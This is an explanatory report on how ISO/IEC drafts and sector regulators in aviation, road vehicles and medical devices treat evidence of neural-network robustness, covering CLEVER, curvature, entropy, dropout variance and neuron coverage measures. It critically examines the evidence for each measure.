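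Weng and colleagues consider the objection answered, but their reply covers only masking steps that the assessor knows to remove, and a certifier often depends on the developer for that knowledge. The reply also doesn't turn an estimate into a bound. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a partial remedy, a metric for how strongly a network masks its gradients, which could reveal masking without a specially designed attack.

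### Curvature

The curvature method relies on the manifold assumption, which *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness* describes as the assumption that data lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the input space. For example, photographs of a car on a turntable may each have a million pixels, but the car's angle alone determines every pixel, so the photographs form a closed curve in a million-dimensional space. A network maps this curve to another curve of outputs. ISO/IEC argue that the simpler the output manifold, for example the lower its curvature, the less the input manifold affects the network and the more robust the network is.

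Analysts can estimate a curve's curvature from three neighbouring points as four times the area of the triangle the points form, divided by the product of its side lengths. The points (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) give a curvature of 1. If the middle point drops to (0, 0.1), the curve is nearly straight and the curvature falls to about 0.2. For manifolds with more dimensions, analysts can fit a flat patch to a point's nearest neighbours and measure how far the data bend away from it.

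ISO/IEC cite a 2024 method by Ali Sekmen and Bahadir Bilgin that uses the manifolds of both the training data and the outputs. The draft doesn't give a formula, a number of neighbours, a rule for scaling the outputs or a test of whether the manifold assumption holds. Scaling matters a great deal because a developer could multiply the weights and biases of the last layer by ten and reduce the curvature of the output scores to a tenth of its value, without changing any label or which perturbations change it. CLEVER doesn't have this problem, because the gap and its slope grow by the same factor.

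Independent evidence for the premise is mixed. *Efficient training of low-curvature neural networks* reports that networks trained for low curvature resisted attacks better than standard ones and predicted equally well. However, the training reduced the curvature of the layers as functions, which differs from the curvature of a set of outputs. It also made the gradients more stable, so the improvement may not be due to curvature alone.

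In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), networks classified pairs of angles, and training with noisier angles produced representations with lower curvature. This partly fits the premise, but with enough noise the curvature became negative (the surface bent like a saddle), so a lower value no longer meant a simpler shape.

Curvature measured on ordinary data also leaves out perturbations that push an input off the manifold. For instance, photographs of a car on a turntable don't contain carefully chosen pixel noise. *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness* analyses perturbations along the manifold and perpendicular to it separately for this reason. Low curvature in the outputs from real photographs gives little assurance that a network is robust to perpendicular perturbations.

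Some definitions of curvature need smooth functions, but a network with ReLU units is made of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), which studies the surfaces where a classifier switches labels, uses smooth activation functions for its curvature analysis and reports little effect on accuracy. A certifier who had to make this substitution would be measuring a different network from the one on sale.

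The draft's phrase "output manifold" most naturally means the network's final outputs. Applied to a hidden layer, the same calculation would give representation-level evidence. *Data representations study of latent image manifolds* examines the curvature of representations inside networks and reports that the difference in curvature between the last two layers correlated strongly with how well a network generalised. Generalisation means performance on new data of the same kind, so this correlation doesn't show how well a network handles fog or attacks.

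### Entropy and dropout

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability given to answer i. With two answers, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 99% to 1% has about 0.08 bits. ISO/IEC treat low entropy across all predictions as a sign of greater robustness.

Low entropy shows that a network is confident, but a confident network can be wrong. A network that gave "car" a probability of 99% for every picture would have an entropy of 0.08 bits on all of them, including foggy and attacked images. An attacker can also keep adjusting an image until the network gives the wrong label a probability of 99%. Multiplying the last layer by ten affects entropy even more than it affects curvature. Scores of 1 and 0 give probabilities of 73% and 27% and an entropy of 0.84 bits, whereas scores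 of 10 and 0 give the same label with an entropy below 0.001 bits.

Training for robustness can even raise entropy. In the noisy-angle experiment, *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* also found that networks trained with more noise spread their probabilities more evenly, so curvature and entropy would rank these networks in opposite orders.

Monte Carlo dropout disturbs the network's internals directly. The tester runs the same input many times, each time switching off a different random selection of hidden units, and measures how much the output varies. ISO/IEC consider a model robust if this variance is low and the predictions are fairly stable for most inputs. They warn that the many runs require a lot of computation and suggest taking fewer samples or applying dropout only to selected layers.

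The variance partly reflects how a network spreads a computation across its units. Suppose one network produces an output of 1 from a single hidden unit, while another adds up 100 identical units that contribute 0.01 each. Both give the same output for every input, so they are equally robust. If dropout switches off each unit with a probability of 10% and scales up the rest to compensate, as is usual, the standard deviation of the output is about 0.33 for the first network and 0.03 for the second. Dropout therefore detects a real internal difference that does not affect how either network responds to fog. The result also depends on the dropout probability the tester chooses, since raising it to 50% triples both standard deviations.

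Neither measure requires changing the input. A tester could compare entropy or dropout variance on clear and foggy images to see how fog affects the network's uncertainty. This comparison would not show whether the network's answers were still right.

### Comparison only

For separability and curvature, ISO/IEC recommend using the methods to compare models and "not in isolation as an absolute assessment of the robustness". A developer could use them to choose between two candidate networks or to compare an update with the previous version, but not on their own to show that either is robust enough. The sentence uses "should", which in ISO documents marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a developer who ignored it could still claim conformity if the final standard keeps this wording.

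The restriction doesn't cover entropy or dropout. The draft applies the same pass rule to them as to estimated failure probabilities, although neither is a probability of failure and the draft gives no rule for converting them into one.

Even a comparison needs a measure that puts networks in the right order. The figures from Weng and colleagues for attacks aimed at random wrong labels show how uncertain this is:

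| Network | Average size of successful attack | Average CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |

The attack makes ResNet-50 look the most robust and Inception-v3 the least, while CLEVER reverses the order. CLEVER's order isn't necessarily wrong, because the attack figures are close together and a better attack might change them. When the attacks targeted the least likely or second most likely label, the two methods agreed on the most robust network, but a buyer choosing among the three would still want more evidence.

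### Mechanistic interpretability as an attack

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. The draft mentions it once, in the passage on misclassification rates under attacks of limited size. That passage lists "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis" among the methods for introducing the perturbation, alongside the fast gradient sign method.

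The draft doesn't define trace variation analysis or cite a source for it. The phrase could mean using knowledge of the network's internals to find inputs that fool it, which would fit the passage but leave the misclassification rate as the only result. It could also mean altering activations directly, but then a limit on the size of the input perturbation wouldn't apply. Or it could mean comparing the network's activations on clean and perturbed inputs. That would be representation-level evidence, but it analyses a perturbation rather than introducing one. The draft doesn't mention probes or sparse autoencoders, two common tools for reading activations.

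The public record of the consultation doesn't show whether anyone objected to this wording or to the SMART citation. The comment page for BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* showed no comments in February 2026, but that was early in the consultation. Greece accepted comments on the ISO/IEC draft until 27 March, and Finland accepted them until 6 April and forwarded them without publishing them. No revised text has appeared since.

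## Neuron coverage, an internal measure that entered standards early

Five years before the draft on statistical methods, ISO/IEC published guidance on testing AI that included several measures of activations. The best known is neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a test set activates above a chosen threshold. It describes the tests more than the network, since a high figure means that the tests activated many units but does not show whether the network's answers were right.

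### From lines of code to units

Software testers have long measured how much of a program their tests run. Statement coverage is the share of instructions that at least one test runs, and branch coverage is the share of alternative paths that at least one test takes. A test can't reveal a fault in a line it never runs, so low coverage means that faults in much of the program could go undetected. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space standard that requires 100% statement coverage for software at two levels of criticality.

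Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because the program that runs the network repeats the same multiplications and additions whatever the input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that in most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the units. They proposed counting units instead:

neuron coverage = (units whose activation exceeds t for at least one test input) / (all units)

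where t is the threshold.

DeepXplore is also a program that generates tests. It starts with an unlabelled picture and at least two networks trained for the same job, and alters the picture step by step to increase a score. If two networks both classify the picture as a car, the score is

F₁(x) − λ₁F₂(x) + λ₂n(x)

where F₁ and F₂ are the probabilities the networks give to "car", n is the activation of a unit that no earlier test has activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the aims. The first two terms push the networks to disagree, and the third raises coverage. Once one network answers "car" and the other "face", at least one of them is wrong, so nobody has to label the picture.

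Pei and colleagues ran this search on 15 networks with 132,057 units in total and found thousands of errors. One driving network correctly steered left in a photograph of a bend, but steered right into the guardrail in a slightly darker version. The generated inputs reached about a third more neuron coverage than the same number of random or adversarial inputs. However, the search rewarded both disagreement and coverage, so the errors can't be attributed to coverage alone. Pei and colleagues caution that high coverage without the disagreement term may not produce many errors.

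Their own illustration shows a weakness of the measure. They imagine a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one unit that responds to noses and another to red. A clown's red nose would activate both units and might lead the network to answer "car". Ordinary tests would rarely include a clown. Neuron coverage counts each unit separately, so a photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car would cover both units without revealing the fault.

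*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes attempts to close this gap by counting combinations of units. The amount of testing required grows quickly. A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs, and each pair has four on-off combinations, so a single layer has nearly two million targets.

### The measures in the 2020 report

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 29119-11, *Software and systems engineering* (2020), introduces testers to AI systems. Clause 9 is about white-box testing of neural networks. According to the table of contents, it covers six coverage measures in two pages, followed by short passages on their effectiveness and on tools.

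The report's definitions clause sets the threshold for neuron coverage at zero. Threshold coverage is the same calculation with a threshold between 0 and 1. Sign change coverage is the share of units that have a positive activation for one test and a negative one for another, with zero counted as negative. ReLU units never go below zero, so a ReLU unit counts as covered only if the tests switch it both on and off.

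Sign-sign coverage also considers how a unit affects the next layer. The tests must show that changing each unit's sign can flip the sign of exactly one unit in the next layer. This resembles a criterion for aviation software that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

The two remaining headings are value change coverage and layer coverage. Layer coverage measures a whole layer at once. Ma and colleagues' top-k neuron coverage, for example, is the share of units that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

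Ma and colleagues also introduced two measures based on the range of activations that each unit showed on the training data. For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides each unit's range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = (sections reached, added up over all units) / (k × number of units)

Each unit's activation range has an upper and a lower boundary. Boundary coverage is the share of all these boundaries that the tests cross.

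The small network from the earlier proof example shows how much these measures differ. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − x), and its output is y = h₁ − h₂. For test inputs of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, h₁ is 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and h₂ is 0.1, 0 and 0. Suppose the training inputs ranged from 0 to 1.5, so that h₁ ranged from 0 to 2 and h₂ from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What the tests must reach | Result |
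|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | An activation above 0 | 2 of 2 units |
| Threshold coverage | An activation above 0.5 | 1 of 2 units |
| Sign change coverage | An activation above 0 and one of 0 or below | 1 of 2 units |
| Top-1 coverage | The highest activation in the layer | 1 of 2 units |
| 4-section coverage | A quarter of the unit's training range | 3 of 8 sections |
| Boundary coverage | An activation beyond the training range | 0 of 4 boundaries |

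The same three tests score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the coverage measure. The input 0.9 alone gives full neuron coverage, and a few training inputs can be enough to activate every unit in larger networks too. Sign change coverage is more informative here because it shows that no test switches h₁ off, so the network's behaviour below x = 0.5 is untested.

The zero threshold does not work for sigmoid units. Johner Institute, a German consultancy for makers of medical devices, raised this objection in a review of the 2020 report. A sigmoid unit's output is always above 0 and below 1, so any single input gives a network of these units 100% neuron coverage, and no number of tests can raise its sign change coverage above zero.

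The problem with boundary coverage is that papers define it differently. An input of 1.6 gives h₁ an activation of 2.2, above its training maximum of 2. Ma and colleagues would count this as one boundary out of four. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* counts only upper boundaries, which gives one out of two. Under Ma and colleagues' definition, if every unit in a ReLU network was inactive for at least one training input, coverage can never exceed 50%, because no activation can fall below the training minimum of zero.

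Chance also affects boundary coverage. If 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images are drawn in the same way, each unit's highest activation is equally likely to come from any of the 70,000. Roughly 14% of the units would then exceed their training maximum on a test image, even though the test images are ordinary.

### Changing coverage without changing the network's behaviour

Most thresholds depend on the scale of the activations, which is arbitrary. With a threshold of 1.5, the three test inputs cover neither unit of the small network, because h₁ never exceeds 1.2. Now double the weight and bias of h₁ and halve its weight in the output:

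h₁ = ReLU(4x − 2)

y = 0.5h₁ − h₂

The activations of h₁ become 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4, and the halved output weight cancels the change. The output is the same for every x, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But coverage has risen from 0 of 2 units to 1 of 2.

A threshold of 1.5 is outside the range that ISO/IEC allow, but rescaling can also change coverage at thresholds within it. At a threshold of 0.5, the tests cover only h₁. If a developer multiplies h₂ by ten and divides its output weight by ten, h₂ reaches 1.0 for the input 0.9, and coverage rises to 2 of 2. A developer could meet a coverage target this way without writing any new tests.

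A threshold of zero avoids this problem, since multiplying a positive number by ten leaves it positive. Coverage still depends on how the network is built. The second network in the earlier example, with units g₁ = ReLU(3x − 2) and g₂ = ReLU(x − 1), gives the same outputs as the first between 0.9 and 1.1, but the input 0.9 activates both units of the first network and only one unit of the second. This is a weaker objection, because two programs that do the same job can also have different statement coverage.

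Pei and colleagues dealt with scale by adjusting each layer. For each input, their software computes

(a − min) / (max − min)

where a is a unit's activation and min and max are the lowest and highest activations in its layer. In the small network, h₁ is the larger activation for all three inputs, so it always becomes 1 and h₂ becomes 0. Coverage is 1 of 2 for any positive threshold below 1, and doubling h₁ no longer affects it.

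This repair works when every unit in a layer grows by the same factor, or when the change leaves the adjusted activations on the same side of the threshold. It fails if the change makes one unit's activation larger than another's. When h₂ is multiplied by ten, the input 0.9 gives activations of 0.8 and 1.0, which the adjustment turns into 0 and 1. This input then covers h₂ and the other two inputs cover h₁, so coverage rises from 1 of 2 units to 2 of 2.

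k-multisection and boundary coverage solve the scale problem more fully, because each unit's range grows along with its activations. The small network keeps its 3 of 8 sections whatever the factor. The score now depends on the training data instead. A single stray training input of 5.5 would stretch the range of h₁ to 10, all three test activations would fall into its first quarter, and the score would drop to 2 of 8. An assessor therefore needs either the training data or the developer's word for the ranges.

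### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Ma and colleagues tested their measures on five networks and two sets of images. Coverage rose when they added images produced by four kinds of attack to the ordinary test images. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a higher chance of finding defects.

The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. Attacks are designed to cause errors, so the new images would have exposed errors whether or not anyone measured coverage. Adding inputs also can't lower coverage, so a fair comparison would need an equal number of extra ordinary images.

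In 2019 Zenan Li and colleagues argued that this confusion ran through much of the research. If each unit's range is divided into four sections, even 100 units have 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible activation patterns. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout this space of patterns, but natural images were very sparse in it. They suggested that the faults credited to high coverage were more likely found because the search was aimed at adversarial examples.

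In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption that higher coverage produces better test sets. They added a term to existing attack algorithms that rewards more diverse activations. The test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer errors, contained less natural images and led the network to favour particular classes. They concluded that increasing neuron coverage may not be a meaningful objective for generating tests.

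Also in 2020, Shenao Yan and colleagues compared test generation guided by coverage with attacks that follow the gradient of the network's error. The gradient attacks were better at finding errors and at producing images that made the network more robust when it was retrained on them. Zhou Yang and colleagues replicated this result in 2022 with a larger network, higher-resolution images and more ways of generating tests.

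The most direct evidence on robustness comes from Yizhen Dong and colleagues, who computed 25 metrics, including measures of coverage and robustness, for 100 networks. They found that coverage had limited correlation with robustness and that improving coverage did not help improve robustness.

These studies mostly used image classifiers and counted adversarial images as the faults. They are strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a stand-in for adversarial robustness. They are weaker evidence about other faults, such as tests that omit a whole category of road scene.

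By 2022, even some researchers who used activations to generate tests had accepted that high neuron coverage cannot indicate how effective a testing approach is. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), for example, accepts this while proposing a testing framework based on easily excited units.

### The case for coverage

Defenders of coverage can accept most of these results, because their best argument is that low scores are useful, whether or not high scores prove anything. If no test activates a unit, nobody has examined that part of the network. For example, if the units that respond only to snow in a driving network stay inactive throughout testing, the testers learn that they need pictures of snow.

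In a precedent from ordinary software, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five Java programs in 2014 and compared each suite's code coverage with its ability to detect faults. The correlation was only low to moderate once they controlled for the number of tests in a suite. They recommended using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program, but not as a quality target.

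The replication by Yang and colleagues also found some evidence in favour of coverage guidance, although it may find fewer errors than gradient attacks. Retraining a network on images from gradient attacks did not repair the errors that coverage-guided methods had found, even when Yang and colleagues restricted those methods to the kinds of image change that gradient attacks can make.

In 2023, Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues proposed NLC as a better measure. It is based on how the activations in a layer vary, separately and together, instead of on how many units exceed a threshold. Critics object that NLC can fall when a tester adds inputs and can change when the same inputs arrive in a different order. Variance, a common measure of spread, can also fall when inputs are added. Activations of 0 and 10 have a variance of 25, but adding a third activation of 5 lowers it to about 17, even though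 the tester has examined more of the network.

Simple coverage is less informative for language models, because a unit produces a new activation for every token, or piece of text. Suppose a unit has a 1% chance of being active on each token, independently of the others. The chance that it stays inactive for 1,000 tokens is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A couple of pages of almost any text would therefore cover nearly every such unit.

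In 2025, Shide Zhou and colleagues presented a different use for coverage in language models. They found that ordinary requests produced significantly different coverage from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A detector based on this difference classified prompts with about 94% accuracy on average. This supports using activations to recognise known kinds of attack, but it doesn't show that a test set with higher coverage leaves fewer jailbreaks undiscovered.

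### Guidance, teaching and a newer specification

ISO/IEC published the report in November 2020, the same month that the studies by Harel-Canada and Yan appeared at a software engineering conference. The drafters could hardly have considered those studies, but the paper by Li and colleagues was more than a year old. Johner Institute complained that the report does not explain how valid the coverage measures are and cites little of the literature. The institute concluded that the report does not describe the state of the art and that auditors of medical devices should not request it.

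Johner Institute gave that advice as a warning and did not describe any auditor who had made such a request. The report contains guidance but no requirements, so no developer had to reach a coverage figure to conform to it. The report's influence is easier to trace in teaching.

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) certifies people who test AI systems. Version 2.0 of its *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026), released on 17 April 2026, requires candidates to be able to describe coverage measures for neural networks. The certificate attests to a person's knowledge, not to the robustness of any particular network.

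Section 3.4.3 of the syllabus teaches neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage. Its definitions differ from earlier ones in ways that affect how coverage is calculated. Neuron coverage uses "a specified threshold", so it is what ISO/IEC call threshold coverage. Boundary coverage counts a unit once if it crosses either boundary. For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides each unit's "possible output range", but a ReLU unit has no highest possible output, so the tester needs a limit such as the unit's maximum output on the training data.

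Dussa-Zieger and colleagues present coverage mainly as a way to find untested areas, which is its most defensible use. They add that few commercial tools support the measures, and that coverage alone doesn't guarantee that a network will generalise well or cope with real-world variation. A network can also have the right activations for the wrong reasons, such as a spurious correlation it has learned. They therefore tell testers to use other techniques too, including adversarial testing. The section doesn't mention the scale problem or the experiments in which higher coverage was associated with finding fewer errors.

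The syllabus lists among its references both the 2020 report and ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence*, a technical specification on testing AI systems published in November 2025. Unlike the report, the specification contains requirements. For instance, developers who claim conformity must follow the test processes and documentation rules of the general software testing standards.

Clause 7.4.4 of the ISO/IEC specification is titled "Specialist test coverage measures". It is at most two pages long, since the contents list shows it starting on page 23 and the first annex starting on page 25. The title doesn't show whether neuron coverage is one of the measures. The definitions clause defines a neuron but no coverage measures, whereas the 2020 report defined several. The list of abbreviations includes MCDC, the aviation criterion that sign-sign coverage resembles, but MCDC also applies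 to ordinary code, so its inclusion doesn't show that the specification covers neuron coverage.

Even if the clause includes neuron coverage, a compulsory target is unlikely, because under the specification testers first identify a system's risks and then choose suitable ways to treat them. A coverage measure is one of many options. The passage on unit testing recommends structure-based techniques for the code beneath the model, not for the model as a whole.

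The specification has not formally replaced the 2020 report. Its foreword doesn't mention a replacement, and the catalogue entry only links the two documents. ISO/IEC still list the report as published, and the British catalogue lists it as current but under review. The Serbian standards institute says that review closed on 5 March 2026. Under ISO's procedures, the responsible committee can now confirm, revise or withdraw the report.

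## Evidence accepted in aviation, road vehicles, medical devices and industrial safety

The general ISO/IEC documents let developers choose their own tests and thresholds. Where a failure could kill someone, developers usually also have to convince a regulator or an independent assessor, and each sector has its own documents on what evidence to present. Judging by their public texts and summaries, none of the documents below requires developers to measure internal representations, though several allow it.

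### Aviation: assurance of learning

Engineers who certify conventional aircraft software trace every requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. They can't do this for a trained network, because nobody wrote its weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for learning assurance, which is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting component meets its requirements, generalises and is robust.

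EASA set out the details in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper is only guidance, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA already uses the concept paper's objectives to set conditions for individual applicants. Binding rules will take longer. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the EU AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is to adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present.

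Nearly all the evidence relates to the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. A developer describes it by parameters and their ranges. For a camera used to detect runways, these might include visibility, sun angle, image contrast and blur from vibration. The ODD can be narrower than the operating conditions of the whole system. If the aircraft may land in 800 metres of visibility but the network needs 1,500, something else has to detect the runway when visibility is between those two values.

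EASA expects developers to evaluate performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. With eight parameters, each divided into four bands, there are 448 combinations of bands from two parameters, compared with 65,536 from all eight. Testing pairs is therefore feasible, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet runway and a blurred image coincide.

### Stable training and a stable model

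EASA distinguishes the stability of the learning algorithm from the stability of the trained model. The first concerns small changes in training, such as replaced data points, labelling errors or different random starting weights. The second concerns fluctuations in the model's inputs during operation, such as sensor noise.

Suppose a developer trains the runway network ten times from different starting weights. Nine of the networks find 97% of runways, and the tenth finds 88%. The training is unstable, but any of the nine could still work well with a noisy camera. Ten other training runs might all produce networks that find 97% of runways and then fail when the camera is slightly noisy. In that case, the training would be stable and the models unstable. Although an aircraft carries only one trained model, unstable training still matters because a routine update could produce a network like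 the tenth.

Networks with equal scores can differ internally, as the pairs of picture-drawing networks showed. A developer could compare activations between training runs as part of the stability analysis, but EASA doesn't ask for this in its guidance, and performance is the more obvious thing to compare.

For the trained model, EASA asks for tests throughout the ODD, including its edges. A separate objective covers adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs outside the domain, and adversarial cases. EASA considers formal verification promising but limited to local results. ISO/IEC 24029 describes these methods, and one task of EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) was to align the agency's concepts of robustness with that series.

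Developers should also put a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. EASA gives a classical formula:

gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension d is the largest number of inputs that networks of this design could label in every possible way. With a d of 100,000, a million training images and a δ of 5%, the bound is about 55 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Lowering it to 1 point would take about 12 billion training images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and suggests using a large test set in the meantime. By a standard inequality, the error measured on 100,000 independent test images that represent real operation is within about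 0.4 points of the operational error, with 95% confidence, regardless of the network's internal structure.

None of these objectives requires measuring activations. EASA's list of design choices to specify includes "activation functions", but these are the formulas that units apply, not the values they produce.

Explainability objectives leave more room for evidence from internal representations. EASA concedes that learning assurance may not give engineers and investigators enough insight into a network's "inner design", and sets further explainability objectives for them. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps and extracting rules from a network as possible techniques. Heat maps usually show only which parts of an input are relevant to the output, but a probe could also help an engineer who needs to know what a network has encoded. EASA also wants requirements for detecting out-of-distribution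 inputs, which are unlike the data the network learned from. That objective doesn't prescribe a method, so a detector could use the network's activations.

### The joint standard and the American objection

SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, are writing a joint standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Regulators could later recognise it as a way to comply with their rules. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group for the standard, WG-114, has since listed ED-324 on its page as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

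According to committee slides on the seventh draft of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only supervised networks that stop learning before deployment. For aircraft, it also excludes assurance levels A and B, the two highest, which apply where failures would be catastrophic or hazardous. The slides equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which suggests that the evidence would be based on outputs.

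According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the draft emphasises the development process over the deployed network. The FAA's list of what matters consists of precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to changed inputs, and completeness of data. An assessor could establish all six without examining the network's activations.

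The FAA works case by case. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network's design and operational design domain (ODD), its training data and process, and test results against its requirements. The function is only advisory, and Collins chose it as a trial partly because the risk was low.

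### Road vehicles: standards and safety cases

Three voluntary documents matter most for neural networks in cars. Approval to sell a car depends on vehicle regulations, which include track tests of emergency braking with a dummy pedestrian.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as low sun hiding a pedestrian from a working camera. Engineers look for such triggering conditions, test the known ones, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

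ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts this approach and the older rules on faulty electronics to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full international standard. A month earlier, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that automotive AI standards paid less attention than general ones to data and to the whole life cycle. The table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800 includes clauses on data, verification and validation, and measures during operation, but no clause heading mentions activations or representations.

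UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer starts with a claim, such as "missed pedestrians do not create unreasonable risk on these roads", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. That evidence might be test results for one claim, an analysis of the training data for another, and the reliability of a second sensor for a third.

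Under a checklist standard, only the listed evidence counts, whereas a safety case can use any evidence if the developer explains why it supports the claim and the assessor agrees. A developer could therefore include a study of activations in a safety case even if no clause mentions one. ISO/PAS 8800 allows the same because it has a clause on assurance arguments.

This freedom also lets a developer assemble a persuasive argument from convenient evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the fire hazard, and that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. This kind of failure is more likely when the evidence includes an unfamiliar technical measure that the assessor can't judge.

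### A pedestrian detector on the road-vehicle route

For example, a network might find pedestrians in camera images and trigger emergency braking. Its operational design domain (ODD) is built-up roads at up to 60 km/h, by day or night, without snow. Following ISO 21448, the engineers list triggering conditions such as glare, a person pushing a bicycle and someone lying in the road. They then use ISO/PAS 8800 to derive requirements for the network, such as missing no more than 1% of pedestrians within 40 metres. They collect images for each condition, train the network and count the misses, so all the evidence so far comes from the network's outputs.

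Next they add a detector of unfamiliar inputs. They record the activations in a late layer for the training images and calculate the average pattern and its usual spread. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed a well-known method of this kind in 2018. For a new image with activations a, it computes

D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where μ is the average pattern for the nearest class and Σ describes how the activations vary, separately and together. Suppose two units have averages of 2 and 1, standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2, and no correlation. An image that produces activations of 3 and 1 has a D of 2. One that produces 2.5 and 1.8 has a D of about 4.1, although it lies slightly closer to the average in ordinary distance, because the second unit hardly ever strays so far. With an alarm threshold of 3, only the second image counts as unfamiliar.

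In the finished car, this detector can serve as a runtime safeguard. When it raises an alarm, the car can slow down or rely more on radar. Ullrich and colleagues describe out-of-distribution detection as a continuous check on the assumption that the data on the road resemble the training data. In ISO/PAS 8800, it fits most naturally under measures during operation.

Engineers also need evidence that the safeguard works. Suppose the network misses 100 pedestrians in 10,000 test images, and the detector raises an alarm for 60 of those misses and for 198 of the other 9,900 images. The share of pedestrians missed without an alarm falls from 1% to 0.4%. But the detector also raises false alarms on 2% of the other images, or about one every five seconds at ten images a second, so the engineers might require an alarm to persist over several images before the car reacts. The detector takes activations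 as input, but the evidence for it is output-based because it consists of counts of alarms and misses.

The same distances can also serve as evidence about the model. Before release, the team might find that images of wheelchair users lie much farther from the average than those of other pedestrians. This representation-level evidence would suggest that the training data contained too few wheelchair users and give the team a good reason to collect more images. It would fit under verification or safety analysis.

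If retraining then brings wheelchair users closer to the average, the team might want to claim that the network now recognises them reliably. An assessor should first check whether distance from the average predicts this network's misses. A network can miss a person even when the distance is short. For example, it may encode a person in a mascot costume in the same way as an advertising pillar, so the activations look familiar and the detector doesn't flag the miss.

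Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a pre-trained model changes its weights and so makes earlier validation obsolete. The detector's averages, spreads and alarm threshold come from the old network's activations, so the engineers have to recalculate them and test the safeguard again after retraining.

### Medical devices: intended use and patient groups

In the United States, makers of most higher-risk medical devices need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that covers a device's whole life cycle and what to include in an application. FDA guidance isn't binding even when final, but a company that doesn't follow it must persuade reviewers in some other way.

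The draft recommends validating performance on data independent of the training data, and reporting results for relevant groups of patients, clinical sites and types of equipment. An average can hide a robustness problem. If software detects a disease in 846 of 900 affected patients scanned on one machine and in 74 of 100 scanned on another, its overall sensitivity is 92%, but it misses 26% of cases on the second machine. The draft also covers monitoring after release and security threats, including inputs designed to cause errors.

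The FDA also asks for a description of the model, including its architecture, inputs and outputs, but this doesn't show reviewers how the network represents a tumour. A developer could submit an analysis of activations as supporting evidence, but it wouldn't replace clinical performance data.

In the European Union, the binding Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use. For all but the lowest-risk software, an independent notified body assesses the manufacturer's evidence. German notified bodies drew up a questionnaire on AI, and Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, adopted a version in 2024. The questionnaire has no legal force, but manufacturers can use it to see what auditors will probably ask.

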